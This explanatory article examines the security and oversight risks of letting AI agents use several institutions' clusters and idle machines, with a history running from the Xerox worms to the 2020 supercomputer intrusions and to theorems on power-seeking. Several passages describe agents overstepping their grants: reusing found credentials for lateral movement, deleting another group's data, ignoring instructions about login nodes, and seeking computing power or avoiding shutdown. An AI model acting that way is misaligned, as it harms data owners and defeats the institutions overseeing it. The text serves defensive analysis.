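# Giving an AI system broad access to institutional networks and idle computers: the oversight and security risks

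## What is granted when an AI system gets machines and network access

Universities, companies and laboratories now let AI agents log in to their servers, submit jobs to shared clusters and use otherwise idle machines. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. More computing power and fewer permission checks make its work faster, but they also let it delete, copy or reach things that nobody meant it to touch, and they give intruders another way in. The possible damage depends largely on the access grant, which is the full set of machines, accounts, data, network routes and computing time that an organisation lets an agent use.

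In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a research group at University A has a simulation that needs 2,400 hours on a GPU, a processor used for heavy arithmetic in machine learning and much of science. The group's own 20 GPUs would take five days. Colleagues at University B and University C each have 40 GPUs that will be idle over a holiday weekend, and all 100 together would take 24 hours if the work splits cleanly into independent pieces. The group asks an AI agent to spread the simulation over the three sites, restart whatever fails and collect the results. All three universities agree to lend "some spare GPUs", but they are lending much more than that.

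A system close to this already exists. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent on a researcher's laptop and connects it to a cluster at North Carolina State University, a second cluster called NCShare and a separate GPU workstation. Researchers can link other clusters where they have accounts, and no institution has to build anything for it. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a Harvard cluster in July 2026, the 19.5% of users who ran agents submitted 55.8% of the jobs.

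### The agent loop on a shared cluster

*AI Coding Agents* (2026), a guide from the University of Southern California's computing centre (USC CARC), describes how the loop works in practice. A small program runs on the cluster under the researcher's account, while the model runs in its provider's cloud. The program sends the model the task and whatever the next step requires, such as file contents, command output or error messages. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out on the cluster and sends back the result, and this repeats until the task is done. Liu and colleagues stress that in their version the model itself holds no credentials. This is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because the program at the researcher's end holds them and uses them to carry out what the model proposes.

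A high-performance computing (HPC) cluster is a group of machines that many users share at once. Users first connect to a login node, a front-end machine where they edit and compile code and submit jobs, specifying the processors, memory and hours each job needs. The scheduler, the software that queues these requests, decides when and where each job runs. It can also fit small jobs into gaps without delaying anyone's reservation, which makes it a natural way to use idle compute (processors or GPUs that are switched on but not currently needed by their owner). Jobs run on compute nodes, which can access the same file systems as the login node.

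*NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) presents the US standards institute's reference design for a high-performance computing facility, which divides it into four zones, for access, management, computing and data storage, each with its own threats. Even a modest job involves three of them, since someone has to log in, run the computation and store the results.

### Computing time brings the rest with it

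The universities in the example meant to lend computing time, but the grant also included credentials, network routes and data. On a normal cluster, it is hard to provide computing time without these.

To submit a job, the agent needs an account and a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a machine that its holder may use the account. Many sites also ask for a second proof, typically a prompt on the user's phone, which an agent cannot answer. Researchers usually get around this by logging in once and leaving the connection open. *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, guidance from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes a setup in which only the first connection needs the prompt. Every later connection reuses the first, including those the agent makes and those to different machines. Liu and colleagues keep their connection open for eight hours. A single approval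 therefore covers a long series of actions that the researcher had not seen when giving it.

The agent also needs a network route out of the facility, because its program has to reach the model provider's servers. Some compute nodes have no internet connection, so *DevOps Engineering HPC & AI*, a guide for cluster users, recommends running the agent where an outbound connection exists or sending its traffic through a relay. The agent can also gain routes inside the facility. At MIT CSAIL, for example, anyone with a job running on a compute node may log in to that node directly for as long as the job lasts.

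A simulation has to read its inputs and write its results, but the account that runs it can usually read much more data. NERSC, a national computing centre of the US Department of Energy, recommends a mode that confines an agent's writing to one working folder, but the agent can still read everything that its user can. The agent then sends some of what it reads to the model provider. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* lists unpublished results, personal data and passwords among the things a researcher may expose this way. The user's sign-in to the AI service also needs guarding, because it is stored in the home directory and works on every node of the Harvard cluster, according to the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*.

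These arrangements could be different. Facilities built them for people, who needed all four things to get any work done, and agents now get access through the same arrangements.

A site can use sandboxes and egress control to remove some of the access it has granted. A sandbox is a confined environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, and egress control limits which outside addresses a machine may contact. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* covers both for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the centre's supercomputer. The user lists the folders and internet domains that commands may access, and the operating system enforces these limits on the commands and any programs they start. NERSC distinguishes these limits from approval prompts, which determine only when the agent must stop and ask.

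Written instructions are weaker than technical controls. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that an agent told not to train models on login machines did so once anyway, after which a script rejected such commands outside a scheduled job. One lapse does not show how often this happens, but it is a fair reason not to treat an instruction as a boundary. Site safeguards also have gaps. NERSC warns that if an agent on a researcher's laptop opens a remote session, it appears on the supercomputer as the user and bypasses the centre's safeguards for agents.

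### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The three universities would want to apply the rule of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule's main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error, and it also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse of a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised suspicion of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier permission check, as a login that stays open for eight hours does.

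For the simulation, least privilege comes to very little at each site: submit jobs to one queue, read one input folder, write to one results folder. (With agents the rule is harder to apply than this suggests, since, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out, nobody knows which permissions a task needs until somebody has set the task.)

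Ordinary accounts work differently. A program that runs under an account has all of that account's permissions, whether or not the task requires them. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority and defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. File access works this way on Unix, the family of operating systems that most clusters use. When a program requests a file, the system checks the account's permissions and allows or refuses the request. The program never specifies which permission it is using. If the agent at University A runs under a professor's account to delete temporary files, it also has the professor's permission to delete ten years of results.

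In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) applied the idea directly to agents and tested it on a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When a scenario left secrets in the agent's working environment, the agent acted outside its task in all ten runs. Ten runs of a scenario designed to produce the problem cannot show how often it would occur in real deployments, but they make it hard to argue that an agent will leave a permission unused just because its task doesn't require it.

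Ambient authority can also lead to a failure in which the program works as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could also have the compiler write debugging output to any file they named, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and Tymshare lost its billing information.

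Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Some of its authority came from the user and some from its own licence, and it had no way to indicate which it was using at a given moment. The code was correct until somebody added the licence. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its permissions gets it to use them on their behalf.

An agent can be misled in more ways than the compiler, which could be misled only through a file name. An agent reads web pages, data files, error logs and other people's notes, and any of these can contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent obey it as an instruction. If the agent obeys, it acts with the researcher's permissions.

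### One key or three accounts

An agent's reach is every machine and record it can affect, directly or through other systems, with the permissions it holds. Security engineers often call this the "blast radius". Permissions combine, so a list of them does not show the agent's full reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve somebody else's request to open it. Parisel's model maps the paths that a configuration leaves open, but does not predict that any agent will take them.

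Suppose that the three universities in the earlier example, A, B and C, run 60, 120 and 40 machines (these numbers are also invented). In one arrangement, the agent gets a single credential for an ordinary staff account at every site. In the other, it gets three separate accounts, each with its own credential. Each account can only submit jobs to the queue for idle machines, read one input folder and write to one results folder. Each machine in those queues has four GPUs.

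| Invented figures | One key for all three sites | Three queue-only accounts |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs working on the simulation | 100 | 100 |
| Machines open to the agent | 220 (60 + 120 + 40) | 25 (5 + 10 + 10), while a job runs |
| Folders it can read | 18 | 6 |
| Folders it can change or empty | 12 | 3 |
| Sites open to a thief with one stolen credential | 3 | 1 |

The simulation gets the same 100 GPUs in both columns, but the single key means fewer interruptions. The agent can install a missing library or hunt for a lost file without waiting for a person to wake up, which may help a good deal over a holiday weekend. The right-hand column also makes the narrow accounts look a little more restricted than they are. As Liu and colleagues note, a program submitted as a job keeps the capabilities of the user's account unless something else contains it. The small numbers hold only if each site's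 file permissions and network rules restrict the running job as tightly as they restrict the person who submitted it.

The left-hand column, however, understates what the key can reach because of lateral movement, which means using credentials or connections found on one machine to get into others. Suppose the agent is working on the login node at A, with the key in its home folder, when a job at C stops because a calibration file is missing. The agent uses the key to look around at B, where it finds a transfer script in another laboratory's shared folder. The script contains a password for that laboratory's data server at C. The agent uses the password to copy the file, the job restarts, and the simulation finishes on time.

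Each login succeeded because the credential was valid, and nobody broke any software. This fits Goel's observation that such risks arise even when every system works as designed. The data server was never among the 220 machines, and its owners had not agreed to any access. Several boundaries were missing: B let a visiting account read another laboratory's folder, the laboratory kept a password in a readable file, and the server accepted that password from any machine. With queue-only accounts, the agent's account at B would have opened only the simulation's own input and results folders. The agent would never have seen the transfer script, and would have had to report the missing file and wait.

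### Three kinds of failure, and whose consent counts

The agent used the data server although no one had granted it access. It makes little difference to the server's owners that the agent did so to finish a legitimate task.

An agent can also do harm without exceeding the access it was granted. For example, if the disk at B fills up, the agent might empty an old folder that holds the only copy of a doctoral student's measurements. This is a side effect, a change that an agent causes but that its task did not require and its operator did not intend. Monitoring for break-ins would not detect the deletion, because the agent's account was allowed to make it. At the University of Southern California, file permissions can let one group's agent delete another group's data, and USC CARC added a separate check that blocks such commands.

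The remaining failure is that an outsider uses the grant. A stranger could plant instructions in a public dataset that the agent downloads, or steal the all-purpose key from the researcher's laptop. Someone unknown to any of the universities would then control 220 machines, and the logs would show the researcher's name. Zheng and colleagues had a harmless version of this attribution problem at Harvard, where people and agents share accounts. They had to trace which program had started each command to tell whether it came from a person or an agent.

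The failures can occur together, as when text planted by an outsider leads the agent to delete a folder it was allowed to delete. They still need different defences. Narrower permissions reduce the harm an agent can do with the access it was granted, but they do little to protect the data server at C if its password is in a file that much of the campus can read.

Consent, the last part of the example, is the easiest to overlook. University A can consent only to what happens on its own machines. Other institutions have different rules, so an agent that follows one campus's rules could break another's with its first command. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy forbids agents from submitting jobs without the user's explicit approval and forbids anyone from leaving an agent in unattended control of the system. NERSC lets users start an agent from a login node in most cases. MIT CSAIL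 runs a script on its job-submission server that kills any agent it finds there.

In Liu and colleagues' system, each linked site's policy applies to the account used there. This is the right principle, but the researcher must know and follow several sets of rules at once, and nobody is in charge of the combined system. Because the installer requires only accounts the researcher already has, one person can connect the machines of three institutions in an afternoon, before anyone responsible for those machines has discussed whether to connect them.

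## Programs on idle computers and linked institutions before AI agents (1978–2020)

Researchers ran programs on other people's idle computers decades before AI agents existed, and between them they encountered most of the problems in the three-university example. Their programs were much simpler than an agent because none chose its own next step, so it is easier to see which boundary held in each case and which was missing.

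### The Xerox worms

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had over 100 Altos, early single-user computers, on one local network. At night many of them only tested their own memory. PARC researchers John Shoch and Jon Hupp wanted to use them all as a single large computer. Histories usually date their first attempts to 1978, though the earliest dated account is Shoch and Hupp's *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980).

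*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) gave the full description. A worm was a computation that ran on several machines at once, with a copy, called a segment, on each. To find another machine, a segment worked upwards from its own network number, sending each machine a short message to check whether it was free. A machine running the memory test replied that it was. The segment then requested a restart over the network, and the idle machine loaded a copy of the worm from the segment and became a segment too. Machines in use did not join the worm, because the Alto's design provided no way to take control of a running program from outside.

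Each segment kept a list of all the others and regularly sent its status to every one of them, so a worm of n segments needed n(n − 1) messages per round, or 12 for four machines and 9,900 for a hundred. When a segment had been silent for too long, the others removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement. Most worms were small. Shoch and Hupp used a set of three-segment worms for an animation program that needed many machines, because one big worm was slow to start and awkward to maintain. Other worms showed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, made wake-up calls by telephone, and tested the network connections between up to 120 machines.

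All of this depended on the goodwill of the Altos' users, some of whom left a disk spinning in an idle machine. Shoch and Hupp called writing to such a disk "a profoundly antisocial act", so they left the disk driver, the code that operates the disk, out of every worm. This was safer than a rule against writing, because even a malfunctioning worm could not write to a disk. They knew of no worm that had tried.

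One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. When someone restarted the memory test on one of them, it ran briefly before the worm took over the machine again, loaded its program and crashed. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could no longer start properly anywhere. The copies still running kept trying to replace the missing one, and every machine they tried crashed. Nobody could tell which machines were still running the worm, and some of those that might have been were in locked rooms.

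The researchers had prepared for something like this because of a worry they admitted was vague. A separate control program could send a special packet that made every running segment stop, whatever else it was doing. They sent the packet, and the worm stopped everywhere. It left 100 crashed Altos around the building, and somebody had to walk to each one to restart it because a crashed Alto could not use the network.

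The packet stopped every segment because the researchers could reach them all over the network and the code that handled the packet was still intact in each one. A segment with damage to that code would have kept running. Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored each worm, kept a log, and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past a limit.

A worm could also exceed its size limit without faulty code. If a two-segment worm had one segment in each half of the network and somebody briefly disconnected the device joining the halves, each segment would lose contact with the other and start a replacement. When the connection returned, the worm would be running on four machines instead of two. More checking between segments helped, and Shoch and Hupp reported that after the test period the worms ran without trouble until somebody deliberately stopped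 them, in one case after more than a month.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the Internet from a computer at MIT. It spread to other computers without their owners' consent by exploiting flaws in common network services, weak passwords, and settings on many Unix machines that let users of trusted computers log in without a password.

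Morris's program destroyed no files, but copies of it piled up until the machines were too slow to use. Morris had included a check for an existing copy on each machine, but he expected administrators to fake the reply, so he had the program ignore the reply one time in seven. Nobody counted the infected machines. The usual figure of 6,000 is a rough estimate, a tenth of the 60,000 or so machines then on the Internet.

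Morris had built no equivalent of the Xerox stop packet. After Morris saw what was happening, a friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to halt the worm, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. Administrators disconnected their sites from the network and waited for programmers at several universities to analyze the worm and send out fixes. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

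The PARC and Morris worms had much in common technically. Both searched for machines, copied themselves and could grow well beyond what their creators intended. But PARC's worms used only machines that had been made available, and people could stop them. Morris's program lacked both restraints, as have the malicious worms since, including the AI-driven ones of 2025 and 2026.

### Condor and the owner's right to the machine

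A few months before the Morris worm, a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a more orderly way to borrow computers. By then many organisations had given each employee a workstation, and Mutka (1988), in *Sharing in a Privately Owned Workstation Environment*, noted that most owners needed less computing power than their machine could supply. Others needed far more, and Litzkow and Livny (1990), in *Experience with the Condor distributed batch system*, called them frustrated users. They also described casual users, who seldom used their machine's full capacity, and sporadic users, who did so in short bursts.

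*Condor* (Litzkow, Livny and Mutka, 1988) presented a scheduler that moved jobs from users who needed more computing power onto other people's idle workstations. Its first design principle was that owners should always have access to their own workstations, so a job running on a borrowed machine was not guaranteed to finish there.

Condor treated a workstation as idle when nobody had used its keyboard or mouse for a while and its processor had little to do. If the owner came back, Condor saved a checkpoint, a record of the job's memory and position from which it could resume, and moved the job to another idle machine. A five-hour job interrupted after three hours therefore had about two hours left to run, plus the time for the move. Without checkpoints, giving owners priority would have meant throwing away the borrowers' work, and there would have been considerable pressure to let a nearly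 finished job keep running. Condor could not checkpoint jobs that started other programs or exchanged messages with them.

Condor also left a job's files on the machine from which the user had submitted it. When a job running on a borrowed workstation opened a file, Condor sent the request to a helper process on the submitting machine, which opened the file with the user's permissions and returned the contents. The user needed no account on the borrowed workstation and no access to its owner's files. Condor thus came close to lending only computing time, as the three universities had intended to do.

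This arrangement slowed the job, because each read and write crossed the network, and made the borrower newly dependent on the host. Whoever controlled the borrowed workstation also controlled the job sending requests to the borrower's own machine, and could in principle have used it to reach the borrower's files. This was a minor concern inside one department, but it becomes a serious one when the machines belong to strangers.

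### SETI@home, BOINC and the McOwen case

The University of California, Berkeley, opened SETI@home to the public in May 1999. Volunteers installed a program on their own computers, and it analysed radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life while the computers were otherwise idle. David Anderson and colleagues at Berkeley then built BOINC, a general version that any research project could use, and SETI@home moved to it in the mid-2000s.

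BOINC volunteers gave detailed consent by installing the software, choosing the projects, and setting the hours, share of the processor and disk space that those projects could use. The projects had to deal with distrust on both sides, since volunteers ran code they could not inspect and returned results from machines the projects could not inspect.

Code signing protected volunteers from intruders who took over a project's public server. Each project signed its programs with a private key, which BOINC advised it to keep on a machine with no network connection. The volunteer's software checked the signature before running a new program, so an intruder without the key could not use the server to send malicious programs to every volunteer. Signing did not protect volunteers from a project that was itself malicious or careless, so they had to trust the people who ran it.

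BOINC checked results by sending the same piece of work to two or more volunteers and accepting a result only if enough of them agreed. Suppose that one machine in 50 returns a wrong result and that the errors are unrelated. Two machines will then both be wrong on about one piece in 2,500, and the project will accept a wrong result only if their errors also match. This calculation fails if one person controls both machines, so projects could have BOINC send the copies to different users. It also fails if the program has a bug, because every machine can then return the same wrong result. Running every piece twice also uses half of the donated computing time for checking.

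BOINC's rules allowed volunteers to run it only on computers they owned or had permission to use. David McOwen's case shows why that rule was worth writing down. McOwen was a computer administrator at DeKalb Technical College, a state-run college in Georgia. In June 1999, he installed distributed.net's software on the college's machines, according to Salon's *Distributed.outrage* (2001). The non-profit project used donated processor time to search for the key to an encrypted message, as a public test of the cipher. The state charged McOwen with computer theft and trespass, which carried up to 120 years in prison, as Harrison (2001) reported in The Register.

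The case ended far more mildly. McOwen pleaded guilty to eight felony counts, seven of computer trespass and one of computer theft, according to *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (Georgia Attorney General's Office, 2002). The judge gave him a year's probation on each count, $2,100 in restitution and 80 hours of community service without access to a computer. *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case* (Bonisteel, 2002) reported that he would have no criminal record under Georgia's First Offender Act.

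McOwen's job let him install software on the college's computers, but it did not give him the right to donate their idle time, as he assumed. A researcher who links three campuses because the installer accepts the accounts is in much the same position. Still, threatening McOwen with 120 years in prison over a screensaver seems absurd, and a guilty plea settles little about the law.

### Grid computing and certificates that expire

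From the late 1990s, supercomputing centres joined their machines into grids, on which a researcher could run one computation at several institutions. A job often had to act for its user while the user was away, for instance to fetch data from another site overnight. Leaving the user's password with each job would have exposed it to every site that handled the job.

The grid developers' solution was the proxy certificate, which became an Internet standard in 2004. A researcher held a long-term certificate, in which a recognised authority vouched that a public key belonged to that person. The matching private key stayed encrypted on the researcher's own machine. The researcher typed a passphrase once, and the software made a new pair of keys and signed a second certificate for it, usually valid for 12 hours. If a job at one site needed to fetch data from another, the site running the job made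 its own pair of keys and the researcher's software signed a certificate for that pair too, so no private key crossed the network. The data site checked the expiry times and the chain of signatures back to the authority.

A proxy's private key had to be stored unencrypted on disk because nobody would be there at night to type a passphrase. The proxy's expiry time limited the damage if someone stole the key. A thief who took a 12-hour proxy three hours after its creation could use it for nine hours, whereas a stolen password works until someone notices and changes it. Short-lived credentials are now common advice for AI agents too.

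Expiring proxies were inconvenient for long jobs, however, because a five-day computation would need ten 12-hour proxies in a row. Many users therefore left a longer-lived credential on a server that issued new proxies as needed, which put many people's credentials in one place. The best-known server of this kind was MyProxy. *Unique Challenges for Incident Response in a Grid Environment* (Barlow and Sharma, 2007), a set of slides by two security staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, lists flaws from 2006 in the main grid software that affected MyProxy. *Deployment tools*, a guide from Jisc, the British universities' network provider, mentions serious incidents in which sites had accidentally shared folders of stored credentials over a network.

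The standard also allowed a proxy to carry only some of its owner's rights, but most proxies carried them all, so a program holding one had what the previous section calls ambient authority until the proxy expired. Web portals made it even harder to trace a job to a person. Barlow and Sharma worried about portals that ran a whole community's jobs under a shared account, because a site then had to rely on the portal's records to learn who had used its machines and when.

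### The Stakkato intrusions, 2003–2005

Most grid users also had ordinary accounts at each site, and the first large intrusion used those accounts. *FBI Major Case 216* (Ricker, Barlow and Adams, 2008) reports that between August 2003 and March 2005 an intruder known as Stakkato got into machines at more than a thousand sites in the United States and Europe, including universities, companies, federal laboratories and high-security military sites. Fifty federal agents worked on the investigation at its peak. Investigators at first seriously considered that a foreign state might be responsible, but they traced the intrusions to a 19-year-old in Uppsala, Sweden, who had begun at 16.

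Abe Singer, a security researcher at the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), gives a candid inside account of these intrusions in *Tempting Fate*. He does not name the intruder, but the dates, targets and methods fit. The intruder had captured passwords on machines at other institutions when researchers used those machines to log in elsewhere. One user logged in to SDSC from a partner institution, and within a minute the same account logged in again from a home internet connection in the Pacific Northwest. The intruder then used that connection to log in to every SDSC system where the user had an account.

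This is lateral movement, and at that stage every login was valid. The intruder then took full control of eight of the centre's several hundred machines. Staff had installed patches on the first of them but had not restarted it, so the patches had no effect. A wrong setting on a file server let the intruder change users' files, copy Singer's inbox and erase a couple of home directories. SDSC disconnected from the Internet until it had corrected the setting. The intruder also shut down a supercomputer's login node, after which the centre changed several thousand users' passwords.

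The official statements were less alarming. San Diego Supercomputer Center's *SDSC Statement on Recent Widespread Cyber Attacks* (2004), issued on 8 April, described a four-day intrusion with no major interruption of service, which is hard to reconcile with all of Singer's account. A week later, according to Roberts (2004) in *Hackers breach supercomputer centers*, a National Science Foundation official said that the intruder had reached partner institutions of TeraGrid, the American supercomputing grid, but none of TeraGrid's own systems. Barlow and Sharma, who had worked on the response, later described a large-scale attack across TeraGrid aimed at its login nodes. Their account deserves more weight, because early statements come out before anyone knows how far an intruder has got.

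Singer had written an article on why SDSC used no firewall, a barrier that filters traffic at the edge of a network, and he did not take it back. Most of the centre's users were at other institutions, so any firewall would have had to let their logins through, and the intruder logged in the same way, often from the same machines. A colleague called the problem "transitive trust". SDSC trusted its users and the users trusted the machines they logged in from, so an intruder on any of those machines was trusted too.

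Barlow and Sharma attributed the intruder's success to three habits at the sites. They generally trusted their users, they were slow to repair flaws that only someone already logged in could exploit, and they left records in users' accounts of the other machines each user had visited. TeraGrid's later additions mostly helped staff notice intrusions and tell one another about them. NCSA kept a database of successful logins that picked out users logging in from places they had not used before. One summary covered 34,067 logins by 389 users from 722 addresses, too many for anyone to read through. TeraGrid's security staff held weekly incident calls, and because people had different usernames at different sites, they built a page for looking up all of one person's accounts. In August 2004, Open Science Grid, another American grid, began drafting a common guide to incidents, which became the *Grid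 Security Incident Handling and Response Guide* (2005).

Investigators traced the intruder from one compromised machine to the next, through several American sites and then France and Croatia, according to Fordham University's report of a talk by Barlow. A Swedish court convicted Stakkato of breaking into Swedish university networks. A 2009 American indictment alleged intrusions at NASA and the theft of source code from the network company Cisco, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish National Charged with Hacking and Theft of Trade Secrets*. Sweden took over that prosecution in 2010. Ricker and colleagues put the total cost in the millions of dollars, mostly for staff time spent investigating, notifying people and rebuilding machines.

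### The European supercomputers, May 2020

Sixteen years after the San Diego intrusion, a very similar one happened in Europe. By then most users logged in with keys for SSH, the standard program for working on a remote machine. Users keep a private key on their own machine and put the matching public key on every machine they want to use. A passphrase can protect the private key, but SSH also allows a blank one. Davenport (2026) points out in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that a site's administrators see only the public key, so they cannot tell whether the private key is protected or even which machine it is on.

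James Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster, Balena, had 400 users. Late on 11 May the team received a warning about ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, with what Davenport calls a weak subject line. The next day they found an account on Balena that the intruder could have reached from elsewhere, and by that evening they knew that somebody had got in that way. On 13 May they concluded that the intruder had compromised the cluster, so they took it offline until 22 May. Davenport believed that the intruder had arrived by "leapfrogging" from other centres where Bath's researchers also had accounts. Researchers commonly have accounts at several centres because they start on a university cluster, move up to larger machines and keep their accounts on all of them.

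Other centres were closing at the same time. A Spiegel journalist counted at least nine affected supercomputers in Germany, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich took its machines off the network, and its director said that somebody had got into the systems and manipulated them (LRZ, 2020). The computing centre in Kaiserslautern found signs of the attack beyond its cluster and shut down several other servers too, according to RHRK's *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure*. The Swiss national centre closed all outside access but kept computing weather forecasts, and it restored user access by 27 May (CSCS, 2020).

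The motive is still in doubt. In a notice quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the security team of EGI, a European federation of research data centres, described a group mining cryptocurrency on academic machines and "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". But the University of Edinburgh said that reports linking the ARCHER incident to mining were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport and others thought the mining might be camouflage. He also reports that in 2026 people without access to classified information still did not know which flaw had given the intruder full control.

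Bath's rules already kept sensitive data off the cluster, which left less for an intruder to find. Many of the university's 25,000 computer users were about to sit their first online exams, and Davenport decided against changing everybody's password. Only people active on Balena during the attack had to change theirs.

Communication about the incident went badly. The Jülich centre told German staff at Cray, ARCHER's supplier, about the danger. They told their British colleagues, and ARCHER learned of it from Cray. The national group for mid-sized machines withheld much of what it knew, and universities outside that group fared considerably worse than Bath. For a time, Bath's own messages about the incident went to spam folders.

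### Expiring credentials, zero trust and stopping every copy

By 2020 operators largely agreed that a computer's owner has priority over anyone borrowing it. Condor and BOINC had shown that owners could reclaim their machines at once without wasting the borrower's work. The McOwen case had shown that the owner is the institution, not whoever holds the administrator's password.

They also agreed that credentials should expire, but had not applied this to all of them. Grid certificates expired after hours, while the SSH keys used alongside them lasted until somebody removed them, and an intruder needs only the weaker of the two. After the May attacks, the Leibniz centre cancelled every user's password and key, and ARCHER began to require both a password and a key with a passphrase, as Duo, a login-security company, reported. ARCHER's requirement makes a stolen key less useful but does not make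 the key expire.

Companies had long protected the edge of their networks and trusted whatever was inside. In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argued that this trust was the weakness, and called the alternative "zero trust". Google rebuilt its internal systems along similar lines after an intrusion in 2009. In August 2020 the US standards institute, NIST, published *Zero Trust Architecture*, which holds that a machine should not be trusted just because of its location on the network or because the organisation owns it. The system should decide on each access request separately, for one session, and grant only the privileges needed for the task.

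This guidance describes the cause of the supercomputer attacks well, though it was not written in response to them. Davenport concluded that SSH had suited a world in which the hostile people were outside. Zero trust can stop a login at Bath from counting as a reason to admit the same person in Edinburgh. It would not have kept either intruder out altogether, because, according to the NIST document, someone with valid credentials can still reach whatever that account is allowed to reach.

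Stopping everything remained the least developed of these practices. Shoch and Hupp could halt all their segments with one packet because they had written them all and shared a network with them. In May 2020 nobody could halt every European centre at once, so each closed itself when it heard the news. Even after ARCHER shut users out, it kept running the jobs already in its queue, according to Computing. Isambard, a regional machine in the south-west of England, also went offline to users but worked through its jobs until the Wednesday morning, when staff removed the remaining ones and began repairs, as HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record. This helped researchers whose jobs had been running for days, but any job the intruder had queued would have kept running too.

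## Early arguments that AI systems would seek computing power and cause side effects (to 2024)

The programs in the previous section looked for machines because people had programmed them to. From the 2000s, some researchers argued that a capable enough AI system would seek computing power without being programmed to, because more computing power would help with almost any task. They were writing years before language-model agents existed, and mostly about an idealised agent that always picks the best action for its goal.

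### The machine that had to settle the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument that AI systems would seek computing power is a thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to how often prime numbers occur. An agent given the task of proving the hypothesis might rationally turn the planet and everyone on it into computing resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes the story from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook and credits it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom told a larger version in which the machine turns the whole solar system into "computronium", or material for computing (recounted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

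More processors raise the chance that the machine in the story will find a proof, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them, so it would take them even without any hostility toward people. It might keep taking processors even after finishing a proof, because it could always use them to check the proof once more.

Stephen Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) made the general case. Bostrom argued that some things raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. The usual examples are resources, self-improvement and staying switched on. The three universities' simulation would take 24 hours on 100 GPUs, 12 hours on 200 and one hour on 2,400, so an agent rewarded only for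 speed would have a use for every GPU on all three campuses. The same is true for a weather forecast or a search for new drugs.

Hardly anyone disputes that computing power is useful. The dispute is over whether an agent would therefore take it, and how much.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner and colleagues, whose final version appeared in 2021, tried to put this on a mathematical footing. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They defined the agent's power in a state s as

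POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over many reward functions R, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards under R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Under this definition, an agent has power to the extent that it could do well at many different goals.

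A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can accept shutdown, which is one final state, or stay on and settle in one of two others. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 1 to the three states. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. Any three different rewards would give the same count. With 1,000 states to settle in instead of two, shutdown would be best in one case out of 1,001.

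The general result requires a symmetry in the environment, in which the agent's options after one action include a copy of its options after the other, as X alone is a copy of shutdown. Swapping the rewards of matching states then turns any reward function that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger. So at least half of the ways to arrange a given set of rewards favour the larger set, which is what "most" means in the theorems. The result holds at every discount rate only if the symmetry is strict, and few environments meet that condition. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, a looser condition on where they can end up is enough, and many environments with an off-switch satisfy it. In the video game Pac-Man, a move that immediately kills the player closes off thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour avoiding it,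 including the many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

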